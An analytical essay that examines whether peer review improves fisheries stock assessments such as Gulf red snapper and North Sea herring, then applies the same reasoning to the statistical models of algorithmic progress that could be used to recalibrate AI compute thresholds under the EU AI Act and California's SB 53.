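There is surprisingly little evidence that the redfish models ICES has reviewed are better than those it hasn't. Supporters of review claim that it catches errors, makes estimates more accurate, and makes catch limits more acceptable to the people they affect. Individual cases support the first claim well, but the second is largely untested, and the evidence on the third is mixed.

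### Errors caught and missed

The National Research Council wrote in 2004 that peer review had "proved valuable for uncovering errors" but was "not infallible". The council based this on experience and didn't measure how many errors reviewers find.

Reviews have worked well in some cases, such as that of the Russian catch missing from the pollock model. Another is SEDAR 74, a research track assessment of red snapper in the Gulf of Mexico. In December 2023, four members of the Gulf council's scientific committee and three CIE reviewers examined the model. NOAA Fisheries' *Gulf SSC Review of SEDAR 74* (2024) reports that they found it unsuitable for an operational assessment and asked for a benchmark with another full review.

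*SEDAR 74 Review* (Rindone, 2024) lists the reviewers' objections and the analysts' replies. The analysts had fixed steepness, which measures how well a depleted stock reproduces, at 0.99. One objection was that a very small stock must produce very few young. At 0.99, a stock reduced to a fifth of its unfished size would still produce 99 percent as many young fish as an unfished stock. With a commonly used formula, even a stock at 5 percent of its unfished size would produce about 95 percent as many.

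Other objections pointed to disagreements more than errors. The reviewers criticized the analysts for leaving out the ages of fish from commercial and recreational catches. The analysts replied that some of the age samples didn't represent the catch. Before 2013, samplers of the commercial handline catch aimed for 100 otoliths (ear bones that show a fish's age) per region and sampling period. They typically took 30 per fishing trip, so about three trips could fill the quota.

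Reviews also miss errors. During a 2018 benchmark of North Sea herring, scientists calibrated natural mortality with an interim version of the model instead of the final one. The mistake affected the scale of the stock estimates, and nobody noticed it until 2021.

Nobody can calculate from such cases what share of errors reviewers catch, because the errors everyone missed are still unknown. Fisheries bodies could find out by planting errors in a model and counting how many a panel finds.

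### Are reviewed models more accurate?

No study seems to have compared the accuracy of reviewed and unreviewed models. Such a study would be difficult because the true size of a stock is unknown. The two groups also differ, because fisheries bodies often choose stocks for a benchmark when the model has problems or the catch limit is controversial. Reviewed models could therefore look worse even if every review improved them.

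A fair test could repeat the National Research Council's 1998 trial with simulated stocks, but put a randomly chosen half of the teams through a review.

The available studies measure how much results change from one assessment to the next. For example, Ralston and colleagues' σ of 0.36 for West Coast stocks implies that two full assessments of the same stock often disagree by more than 50 percent. But these changes are a poor measure of accuracy, because a large change may correct an earlier mistake.

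### Moving reference points

Reference points change too, and a stock's official status depends on them as much as on the biomass estimate. Silvar-Viladomiu, Minto and colleagues (2021), in *Moving reference point goalposts and implications for fisheries sustainability*, tracked these changes in ICES assessments between 2011 and 2019. They found at least one change for 50 stocks, 64 percent of those with suitable data:

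| Reference point | Number of changes | Largest increase | Largest decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMSY | 79 | 74% (North Sea cod, 2015; West of Scotland cod, 2019) | 73% (Iberian sardine, 2019) |
| MSY Btrigger | 51 | 145% (North Sea plaice, 2017) | 64% (Rockall haddock, 2019) |

Status is the estimate divided by the reference point, so

change in status = γ/δ − 1

where γ is the new estimate divided by the old one, and δ is the new reference point divided by the old one. When the 2025 mackerel benchmark raised both the biomass and MSY Btrigger by 60 percent, γ and δ were both 1.6 and the status stayed the same. By contrast, suppose a stock is at twice its MSY Btrigger, and a benchmark raises the trigger by 145 percent without changing the biomass estimate. The stock is then at only 82 percent of the new trigger, and the advice rule calls for lighter fishing.

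Silvar-Viladomiu and colleagues found that changes in the stock estimates and in the reference points only occasionally cancelled out, as they did for mackerel, although scientists commonly assume that they do. For biomass, the correlation between the two changes was 0.53 over the whole time series and 0.33 over the last five years. For fishing mortality, there was no significant correlation. Over the whole time series, most of the revisions in status came from changes in the reference points, not from new estimates of the stock.

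Average stock status was about the same before and after the reference points changed, with no significant difference. This is fairly good evidence against the suspicion that scientists generally move reference points to make stocks look healthier, but it doesn't rule out that they did so for a particular stock.

Many of the changes had little to do with new information about the fish. ICES adopted its current framework for maximum sustainable yield in 2009 and gradually standardized its methods. In 30 cases it changed how it defined FMSY, and this explained about 40 percent of the variation in the size of FMSY changes. Scientists revised natural mortality in only 11 percent of cases. Ten of the old FMSY values were provisional or borrowed from other stocks. On average, these were higher than their replacements, so they had allowed heavier fishing. With the standard methods now in place,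 changes may have become less frequent since 2019.

There is some evidence that the updating itself is useful. Scientists at an ICES workshop on reference points presented a test that withheld recent data and made forecasts one to five years ahead. The results supported re-estimating reference points with newer data at every benchmark, but the test did not assess whether the reviewers add anything.

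### The Great Red Snapper Count

The Gulf red snapper assessment is one of the few reviewed assessments that can be checked against an outside estimate. In 2017, scientists from several universities began a federally funded project to estimate how many red snapper live in US waters of the Gulf. Mississippi State University Extension's *Count provides insight red snapper abundance* puts the project's cost at $12 million, about 175 times that of the 2025 CIE review of menhaden.

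The organizers paid six teams $100,000 each to propose a design, according to the Gulf Council. They then combined the best ideas and specified the habitats and depths to cover, the target precision and a tagging study.

Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Red Snapper Count Discovers 'Great' Gulf Snapper Population* (2021) reported an estimate of 110 million fish, about three times the 36 million in the federal assessment completed in 2018. *The Great Red Snapper Count*, from the Harte Research Institute, which led the project, later gave a figure of more than 118 million. The institute attributes most of the difference from the federal assessment to fish over uncharted parts of the seabed.

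If the count is right, the assessment missed about two-thirds of the fish and its reviewers didn't notice. But the count is an estimate that the team calculated from a sample of places. Errors in estimating how much of each habitat exists, or how many fish the cameras miss, would affect the total.

In *Final Report Great Red Snapper Count Released*, NOAA Fisheries said it expected the count to be an important input to the next assessment. Reviewers rejected that assessment, SEDAR 74, in 2023. They thought it was "premature" to include the count because nobody had quantified its possible biases and there were no suitable data on the sizes and ages of the fish.

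The analysts had tried several ways of using the count. When they forced the model to match it in the eastern Gulf, the model fitted other data worse, including a longline survey. The sources therefore conflict under the model's assumptions, but the worse fit doesn't show which of them is wrong.

The reviewers suggested that a separate team, including scientists who worked on the count, estimate the bias of each survey method so that assessment scientists could use the count without treating it as exact. They also suggested checking the model's results against the count. The analysts replied that they couldn't do this yet because they didn't know what share of the fish each method detects, so scientists still didn't know how accurate the assessment was after a $12 million project.

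SEDAR scheduled the review of the next assessment, SEDAR 98, for September 2026. SEDAR (2026) lists 27 papers for the assessment's data workshop. None of their titles mentions the count, although the analysts could still have used it.

Even if there are three times as many fish as the old assessment estimated, the stock can't necessarily support three times the catch. The catch figures stay the same, so a larger stock implies that boats were taking a smaller share of it and that each fish contributed less to replacing the catch. If many of the extra fish live where boats rarely go, a higher limit could also mean heavier fishing in the usual places.

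### Reviewers with the same assumptions

The count supports the concern that reviewers overlook the same problems as the analysts. A panel of assessment scientists can examine how a model uses its surveys, but is less likely to ask how many fish live outside the surveyed areas.

Outside reviewers can disagree with the analysts without changing the model. The SEDAR 74 panel challenged three of the analysts' basic choices: the steepness value, the treatment of ages and the division of the Gulf into three areas. The panel preferred two areas because the analysts had so little data from the east that they had to borrow many values from the central area. However, the Gulf Council's *Gulf SSC Review of SEDAR 74* reports that the council's scientific committee voted 14–9 to continue with three.

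Adding more experts from the same region doesn't always help. In 2021, a member of the scientific committee asked whether colleagues who had helped lead the snapper count should vote on a related study (Gulf Council, 2021). Those colleagues knew the most about the new method but also had the most obvious stake in it.

A panel could instead include a survey statistician from another field, who would know little about snapper but a lot about estimating a total from a sample. Fishers also bring different assumptions, because they see places and seasons that the surveys miss. But some benefit from a higher estimate, so panels should treat their reports as a reason to check the data, not as a correction to the model.

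### The 2026 evaluation on the West Coast

Reviews might still be worthwhile if they made people more willing to accept catch limits. This was one reason the Pacific Fishery Management Council (2026) evaluated its process. The council said that recent assessments had caused growing tension and that both West Coast science centers had warned of limited capacity.

Remington and colleagues held ten focus groups and three individual interviews in 2025, with nearly 40 people in total. They also read policy documents and watched council meetings. Participants praised the reviews as rigorous, and the consultants concluded that the process provided high-quality scientific review. But they asked about perceptions, which they acknowledged may not match reality, and didn't test whether the reviews improve the models.

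Their main criticisms were about how the process is organized:

- **Redundant steps:** The Scientific and Statistical Committee often revisits technical questions that a STAR panel has already settled, sometimes with the same people involved.
- **Long gaps:** When many years pass between benchmarks, a stock's status and catch advice can change suddenly.
- **Capacity:** There are too many stocks for the available analysts, and experienced staff are leaving or burning out.

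The consultants proposed limiting second reviews to cases with a material error, new data or a failure to follow the terms of reference. They also wanted to divide each panel's work into three stages, with time between them for analysis.

The first version of the evaluation contained five false citations. The consultants had used ChatGPT to compile reference lists and hadn't checked them properly. They said the problem had hampered discussion of the evaluation at meetings in March and April 2026, and issued a corrected version in May.

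Four of the false citations didn't appear in the text at all. The consultants had also used ChatGPT to pick out themes and quotations from the interview transcripts, and several of the "quotations" were summaries of what participants had said. This is a more serious problem because the interviews were the main evidence, so the findings are harder to trust. The consultants said they had reviewed the themes themselves and had corrected, relabeled or removed the quotations.

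The Pacific Fishery Management Council's scientific committee wrote in its *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on Stock Assessment Process Review* (2026) that it "continues to lack confidence in the report and its conclusions". It cited unrepresentative sampling, poor quality control and unclear methods of analysis.

The committee nevertheless supported proposals for fewer redundant reviews, as long as it could reopen a discussion when necessary, and for more use of simpler assessment methods. Its support for fewer repeat reviews is more persuasive than the evaluation itself, because the committee would give up some of its own chances to intervene. But it warned that the three-stage panels could add redundancy and make scheduling harder.

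### Why fishers lose confidence

The Pacific Fishery Management Council's industry advisers blamed the loss of confidence mostly on large swings between assessments, and disagreed that people mainly need better explanations (*Groundfish Advisory Subpanel Report on Stock Assessment Process Review*, 2026). Several recent assessments had given very different biomass estimates for the same past years. The advisers added that swings in catch limits make it risky to invest in boats and processing.

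Their complaint is reasonable. If scientists say that a stock had 10,000 tonnes of fish in 2015 and later say it had 5,000, a clearer explanation of uncertainty won't make the first number more useful. More frequent updates would introduce new data gradually, but a change of method would still cause a jump in the estimate at the next benchmark.

The advisers proposed an automatic review whenever an assessment differs from the last one by a set percentage. It would happen after the STAR panel and before the scientific committee's decision, and would let fishers suggest reasons for the change. The scientific committee objected that a change in the catch limit alone should not trigger another review. NMFS (2026) called for strict rules for repeat reviews so that assessments get equal treatment whether they raise or lower the limit.

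A trigger based on how much a new assessment revises past biomass estimates, up or down, could satisfy all three. It would address the inconsistency the advisers complained about without depending on the catch limit. But the threshold would have to be high. If assessments vary as much as Ralston and colleagues found, and their errors are independent, about 43 percent of full assessments would differ from the previous one by a factor of at least 1.5. About 17 percent would differ by a factor of two or more, so a threshold of two would probably lead to a more manageable number of extra reviews.

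### Pressure and ignored advice

People who stand to lose from a catch limit have good reason to challenge the science behind it. In 2004, the National Research Council found that almost none of the 118 members of U.S. fishery councils had a background in stock assessment, and warned that economic concerns often overrode the best science. Councils now can't set limits above what their scientific committees recommend, so anyone who wants a higher limit has to get the science changed, and some of the pressure has moved to the reviews.

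The National Research Council reported that stakeholders often sue when a fishery management council fails to convince them that it has used the best available science. Courts then look at whether the agency followed fair procedures and explained its decision. A documented independent review can help the agency show that it did both, even if the review doesn't persuade the people who sued.

Outside the United States, governments can often exceed the advised catch, as they have for mackerel and North Sea cod. Careful reviews can still be useful, because the advice can influence the limit even when governments exceed it. The expected mackerel catch for 2026 was more than twice the advised amount, yet nearly 50 percent below the catch expected for 2025. Governments might have made some of this cut anyway, since the stock was clearly declining. A reviewed estimate also lets the public see how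 far a government has exceeded the advice.

### Cost and delay

Delay is a bigger drawback of reviews than the reviewers' fees. NMFS says it takes three years for the latest survey data in a West Coast groundfish assessment to affect catch limits. For example, an assessment completed in 2025 with survey data from 2024 determines the limits for 2027 and 2028. Most of this time goes into preparing data, building the model and adopting limits, but an additional review can lengthen the wait. Meanwhile, managers keep using the old assessment, which may be worse than the new one.

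NMFS and the scientific committee both want to save full benchmarks for the stocks that need them and use simpler methods for others. NMFS is also considering a ten-year calendar so data providers and analysts can plan their work. This seems better than shortening every review, because a rushed panel may miss errors.

### Cuts and the 2025 shutdown

Staff losses and a federal government shutdown have recently made the delays worse. The shutdown lasted from October 1 to November 12, 2025, but some assessments lost much more than six weeks. SEDAR's *Government Shutdown Impacts* includes these changes:

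| Gulf stock | Step | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red snapper | Review workshop | April 2026 | September 2026 |
| King mackerel | First assessment webinar | April 2026 | May 2026 |
| Gray triggerfish | Working group reports | October 2025 | January 2026 |

On the West Coast, an October 2025 review of widow rockfish went ahead without the analysts and several members of the scientific committee, because they were federal employees. The analysts had supplied the requested documents, but nobody could question them at the meeting. According to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Responses to Requests for Jan 2026 Supplemental Review*, the committee then asked for a second review so that everyone could take part.

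The understaffed Southeast Fisheries Science Center has also had to hand over work. The Gulf Council (2026) reports that the University of South Florida is taking over the analysis of gag and red grouper in the Gulf. Florida's wildlife agency will carry out the gag assessment with the university, and both stocks will still go through SEDAR. The change adds analysts and could bring in new ideas, but the new team will need time to learn the data and models.

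Reviewers are scarce as well. SEDAR (2026) discussed using panels made up entirely of CIE reviewers when no suitable local experts are available. Some of its partners were uncomfortable with the idea. Such panels would be more independent but would know less about the region's fisheries.

In the Northeast, managers have replaced some planned assessments with updates of the data or catch projections, according to the Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *Stock Assessments*. The updates are much quicker, but they don't give scientists the same opportunity to find problems in the model.

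The loss of data may do the most lasting damage, because agencies can reschedule a review but can't go back and sample past catches. Funding problems interrupted the sampling of catches from headboats, which take paying anglers out to fish. In the Gulf Council's *Report of the Gulf SSC Review of the 2026 Interim Analysis* (2026), the scientific committee therefore recommended moving away from the headboat survey in its work on lane snapper.

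It is too early to know whether the cuts have made stock estimates less accurate. Any effect of losing reviews will also be hard to separate from the effects of losing analysts and data, because the same agencies lost all three at about the same time.

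## The models that would recalibrate compute thresholds

No compute threshold depends on a statistical model yet. However, researchers have published several models that estimate how fast AI training is becoming more efficient, and a regulator could use one to adjust a threshold.

### Why thresholds go out of date

Compute thresholds are set in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities.

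Researchers account for better algorithms and data by using effective compute, which is actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If training has become eight times as efficient since a law took effect, a run of 10^24 FLOP now produces a model about as capable as one that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP back then.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year, but it also misses some that are as capable as those it originally covered.

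### Who can change them

Under Article 51 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission can change this figure through a delegated act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

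On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The EU had amended the AI Act that July through the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but the online text of Article 51 still listed the compute threshold as 10^25 in September.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations to train. Its strictest duties are for those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to these definitions to the Legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Legislature decides whether to adopt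 them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to a California Assembly analysis.

Some researchers also want an international agreement that would forbid training above a fixed amount of compute. No such agreement was in force in late 2026. The choice of model for revising the cap would matter more there than under EU or California law, because a cap that is too high would allow the training the agreement is meant to prevent, and one that is too low would forbid harmless work.

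Regulators also have to decide what a revision should achieve. Under the California law, the definition should cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) links the yearly review to the concern that the law will cover more and more developers, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* raises the opposite concern, that a fixed threshold will miss powerful models trained with less compute.

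These aims lead to very different thresholds. If the largest budgets keep growing fivefold a year, a threshold that follows them would rise from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 in two years. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a threshold that follows the capability would fall to 1.25 × 10^25 in the same period, 200 times lower than the first. Only the second aim requires a model of training efficiency, and reviewing that model can't settle which aim is right.

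### The 2024 model

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. For each one they needed the publication date, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the amount of training text, and a score for how well it predicted text from Wikipedia or another standard collection. They started from a known relationship:

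L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error in predicting the next piece of text, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants. The effective values of N and D are assumed to grow by a constant percentage each year, so that a newer model performs like an older one with more parameters, trained on more text.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates of improvement add. If better methods halve the parameters needed every 24 months and the text needed every 12 months, the compute needed halves every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8. The actual estimate was 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

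The model's estimate of algorithmic progress is whatever improvement size and data can't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity growth. Anything the model leaves out, including better training text, can end up in the estimate. The estimate also covers pre-training, the first stage, but excludes the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant or teach it to reason through problems.

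The model also assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate at every scale and is the same in every laboratory at a given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by one of the 2024 study's authors, calls the assumption about laboratories "clearly false". It reports researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that the true rate of improvement might therefore be up to nine times slower.

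### Gains that depend on scale

The 2024 estimate implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues noted that their data did not directly show a gain even half that large. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of the estimated gain by training small models with and without particular innovations.

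Most innovations helped little. Together, the tested changes made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, an older type of neural network, whereas multiplying their individual gains would have given 21.7. The important exception was the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

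Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute levels of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. Two changes whose benefits grow with scale accounted for 88 percent of this gain on a logarithmic scale: the move from LSTMs to Transformers, and a correction published in 2022 to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text.

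An example adapted from Byrnes (2026), *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, shows why this is a problem for recalibration. Suppose developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and then change nothing except the size of their models. By 2025 the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM has grown tenfold, because the models are larger. The 2024 method would count this as a tenfold gain in efficiency, and a regulator who trusted it would lower a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to 10^24. But matching the capability that a Transformer reached with 10^25 FLOP in 2018 would still take 10^25 FLOP.

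The rate of improvement depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of modern models improves by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs but not at all against ordinary Transformers. For a legal threshold, the sensible comparison is with the methods developers used when the legislature set it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* seems premature in treating scale dependence as settled and calling the standard model misspecified. The largest model in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale dependence would.

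### Faster estimates from newer models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with scores on 38 tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. (AI researchers call such tests benchmarks, which have nothing to do with benchmark reviews in fisheries.) They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models into one capability scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. Then they used the equation

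capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k measures how much compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family differ in size but use the same training recipe. With the average k of 0.168, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Depending on the Llama family, the estimates ranged from 1 to 50.

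Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a more direct method. For each test score, he found the least compute any model had used to reach it so far, and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median across score levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average with subjective weights was about 60-fold. Rates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold.

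One reason for the gap is that Scher measures how quickly others can match a capability somebody has already reached. This is easier than reaching it first, partly because developers can train a small model on the output of a large one (distillation). Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capability with 3 percent of its training compute. Ho and colleagues (2025) left out models they knew to be distilled, while Scher argues there is no good reason to exclude them.

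For a threshold meant to catch a dangerous capability, Scher is probably right, because the danger is the same however the developer reached it. But the answer also depends on which compute counts under the law. If a regulator includes the large model's training compute in the total for the small model distilled from it, that total is no longer low. A panel would have to make sure that the model used to recalibrate the threshold counts compute the same way the law does, just as fisheries scientists have to recalculate reference points when they change the assessment model.

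*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates, including the 2024 result, a 9-month halving time for image recognition (interval 4 to 25 months), and a much lower figure for gains that don't depend on scale. Pooling makes an average more reliable if the estimates measure the same thing, which these don't. Epoch AI instead gives a best guess of 10-fold a year for all stages of training, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

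Byrnes, at the other extreme, thinks improvements to the core training methods have added up to less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. A small model he discusses, nanochat, matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 at about one six-hundredth of the cost. His rough guess is that cheaper hardware and better use of it explain a factor of 15, better methods a factor of 5 and better data a factor of 8. Methods and data together would then have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 40 in seven years, a halving time of about 16 months.

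### What the disagreement does to a threshold

If the compute needed for a given capability halves every h months, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP should after 24 months be

10^25 × 2^(−24/h)

The rounded interval from the 2024 study gives these results:

| Halving time (months) | Threshold after 24 months (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| 8 | 1.25 × 10^24 |
| 14 | 3.0 × 10^24 |

The highest threshold is 8.5 times the lowest. A developer who uses 10^24 FLOP would be exempt under the central estimate but covered if the true halving time is 5 months. The error compounds, so if nobody corrects the rate for four years, the highest threshold grows to 72 times the lowest.

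Epoch AI reports that recalculating the 2024 study's interval with updated data widened it to a fall of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year, with the same central estimate of about 3-fold. With that interval, the threshold after two years could be anywhere from 2.4 × 10^21 to 4.4 × 10^24, an 1,800-fold range.

The central estimates of the different studies are even further apart:

| Estimate | Annual fall in compute needed | Threshold after 24 months (FLOP) |
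|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, core methods only | 1.3-fold | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.7-fold | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^21 |

Which estimate to use depends partly on the question being asked, since the estimates cover different stages of training and different kinds of progress. A regulator could narrow the range considerably by specifying what to measure. But the studies most relevant to a regulator, because they include recent models and later stages of training, have some of the widest margins of error.

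### Data checks and sensitivity runs

Many of the tests that fisheries panels use would work on these models, and researchers have already run some of them.

Developers have not published the training compute of many leading models, so outsiders have to estimate it. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates such as 200-fold a year because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute figures for a couple of models. His method is especially vulnerable to such errors because it picks the model trained with the least compute at each capability level, so one figure that is much too low can set the trend. Outsiders can check the figures for models with published details, as he did, but not for most leading commercial models.

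Ho and colleagues (2024) tested the sensitivity of their results by trying about 90 versions of their model. The ten best together gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, which suggests the central estimate doesn't depend much on the exact equation. However, versions in which the benefits of scale changed over time fitted about as well as the one they chose, so the data couldn't settle the question that Gundlach and colleagues later raised.

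Scher left out one model at a time. At one capability level, this moved the estimate from 26-fold a year to about 9,500-fold. He concluded that outliers weren't the main reason for his fast rates, since the lowest results at most levels were still high. That is good evidence against a rate as low as 3-fold for catching up, but it doesn't establish the actual rate.

The results also depend on which tests are used. Ho and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models scored higher on a coding test, and lower on a test involving images, than their overall capability predicted. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the leader in mathematics but not in software engineering. A regulator concerned about cyberattacks would want a trend for that skill, which a general index may not follow. Developers can also train specifically for well-known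 tests. Scores then rise faster than capability, much as catch rates can hold steady while a fish stock shrinks.

### The hindcast

Ho and colleagues (2024) withheld one language model at a time and predicted its score from the rest. The predictions explained about 91 percent of the variation in scores. This is a useful check, but it is easier to pass than a hindcast because the remaining data included other models from the same period. A hindcast would fit the model to data up to a cutoff such as 2020 and forecast the later results. The data and code are public, so a panel could run one now.

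Ho and colleagues (2025) tested a forecast from September 2024, a date they deliberately chose to be difficult. The forecast slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, arrived just after the cutoff. However, they forecast how capable the best models would be, and a threshold depends on how much compute a given capability will take.

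DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model trained with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, scored 65.9 on an index of ten tests in September 2025. In a published forecast, Scher predicted that a year later the model that reached 65 with the least training compute would use about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80 percent interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. A critic of his method predicted 3 × 10^23. The forecast date has passed, so a panel could score both predictions, provided it uses the 2025 version of the index.

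The baseline for judging Scher's forecast would need to be chosen with care. Suppose the model that used the least compute took 4 × 10^23. Scher's forecast would be off by a factor of 2.1, and a naive forecast of no change by a factor of 9.5. On a logarithmic scale, his error would be 0.33 times the naive one, which is an excellent score. But some progress was expected, so a fairer baseline is the older rate of progress, 3-fold a year. That rate would have predicted 1.3 × 10^24, giving him a score of 0.65. Even a good score would rest on a single observation, and his interval was 100-fold wide, so the result would probably fall inside it.

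### Simulations and the missing experiment

Ho and colleagues (2025) also simulated test scores to see whether their method could detect a sudden doubling in the speed of progress. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months. But when the simulated progress was steady, it raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average. If a real acceleration has a 10 percent chance of occurring in a given period and the method always catches it, only about 23 percent of alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to prompt further investigation, which seems right, because an alarm alone would be a poor reason to change a legal threshold.

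This simulation tested for changes in speed, not for errors in the estimated rate. A cross-test of the 2024 model would be more useful. Analysts could simulate laboratories with different methods and budgets, include gains that grow with scale, and check whether the model recovers the true rate. Whitfill's criticism suggests it might not, since laboratories with better methods may also have more compute.

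A deeper problem is that the two explanations for progress are hard to separate, like the small stock and the large stock that produced the same survey index. Suppose the capability of the best models rises by 0.55 units a year, as Ho and colleagues (2025) found, while their training compute grows fivefold. The share that compute explains is k × ln 5, and the rest must come from algorithms and data:

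| | Compute helps more | Compute helps less |
|---|---|---|
| k | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Gain from compute | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Gain from algorithms and data | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Annual fall in compute needed | 3-fold | 20-fold |
| Threshold after 24 months (FLOP) | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^22 |

Both values of k are close to those Ho and colleagues estimated from Llama models, and both fit the overall trend perfectly. As long as compute grows steadily, more years of the same data won't show which value is right. A pause in compute growth would help, because the models predict different rates of progress when compute isn't growing.

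Unlike fisheries scientists, who can't restock the North Sea as an experiment, AI researchers can measure k directly by training models at several scales with recipes from different years. Gundlach and colleagues did this at small scale. Near 10^25 FLOP it would be extremely expensive, and the companies that could afford it have the most to gain or lose from the answer. Some of them may already have suitable results from their own research.

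The worst data gap is in the later stages of training. Epoch AI says there are too few public data to estimate a trend in the compute these stages use. Until developers supplied the figures, a panel couldn't run a meaningful hindcast or retrospective analysis for them, however good its model.

### Whether compute is the right thing to measure

One response is that regulators should stop using compute. Gundlach and colleagues argue that a single measure of training efficiency captures only part of algorithmic progress. They cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though it also requires much more compute each time someone uses the model. A training compute threshold doesn't count that extra compute. It can also miss a distilled model and cover a large but badly trained model that poses little danger.

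The usual reply is that a threshold is only a first filter. In the EU, a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model's capabilities don't pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge. The Commission can also designate a model as posing such a risk. The threshold then mainly determines which models regulators examine first and who bears the burden of proof.

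The alternatives have practical drawbacks too. According to CounselStack, California's Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Capability tests do badly on the first criterion because developers can't run them until they have a model to test.

The reply is convincing for moderate errors. If a filter is a few times too low, some developers have to submit evidence that their models are harmless, and if it is a few times too high, regulators can still designate the models it misses. The reply is less convincing when the estimates differ by a factor of a thousand or more, because a regulator who chose the lowest would have far too many models to examine. It doesn't apply to an international cap that forbids training above a certain amount of compute.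 Such a cap has no second stage to examine what a model can do, so it would need a much more accurate estimate than any of these studies provides.

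## A review process for compute threshold models

Nobody seems to have published a procedure for reviewing the statistical model that would be used to revise a compute threshold, though several authors have called for regular reviews of the thresholds themselves. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends reviewing them at least once a year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, adds that regulators would need experts and data. It also cites a survey in which US agencies were more likely to carry out reviews if they had a clear interval for them.

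*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) came closest. They proposed regularly convening an expert panel to revise the limits, but acknowledged that this leaves open how the panel would choose a number. They suggested adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than any earlier model, and adding a substantial safety margin. The rule is simple, but one wrong compute figure could set the threshold, much as wrong figures in a database once pushed Scher's estimate up to 200-fold a year.

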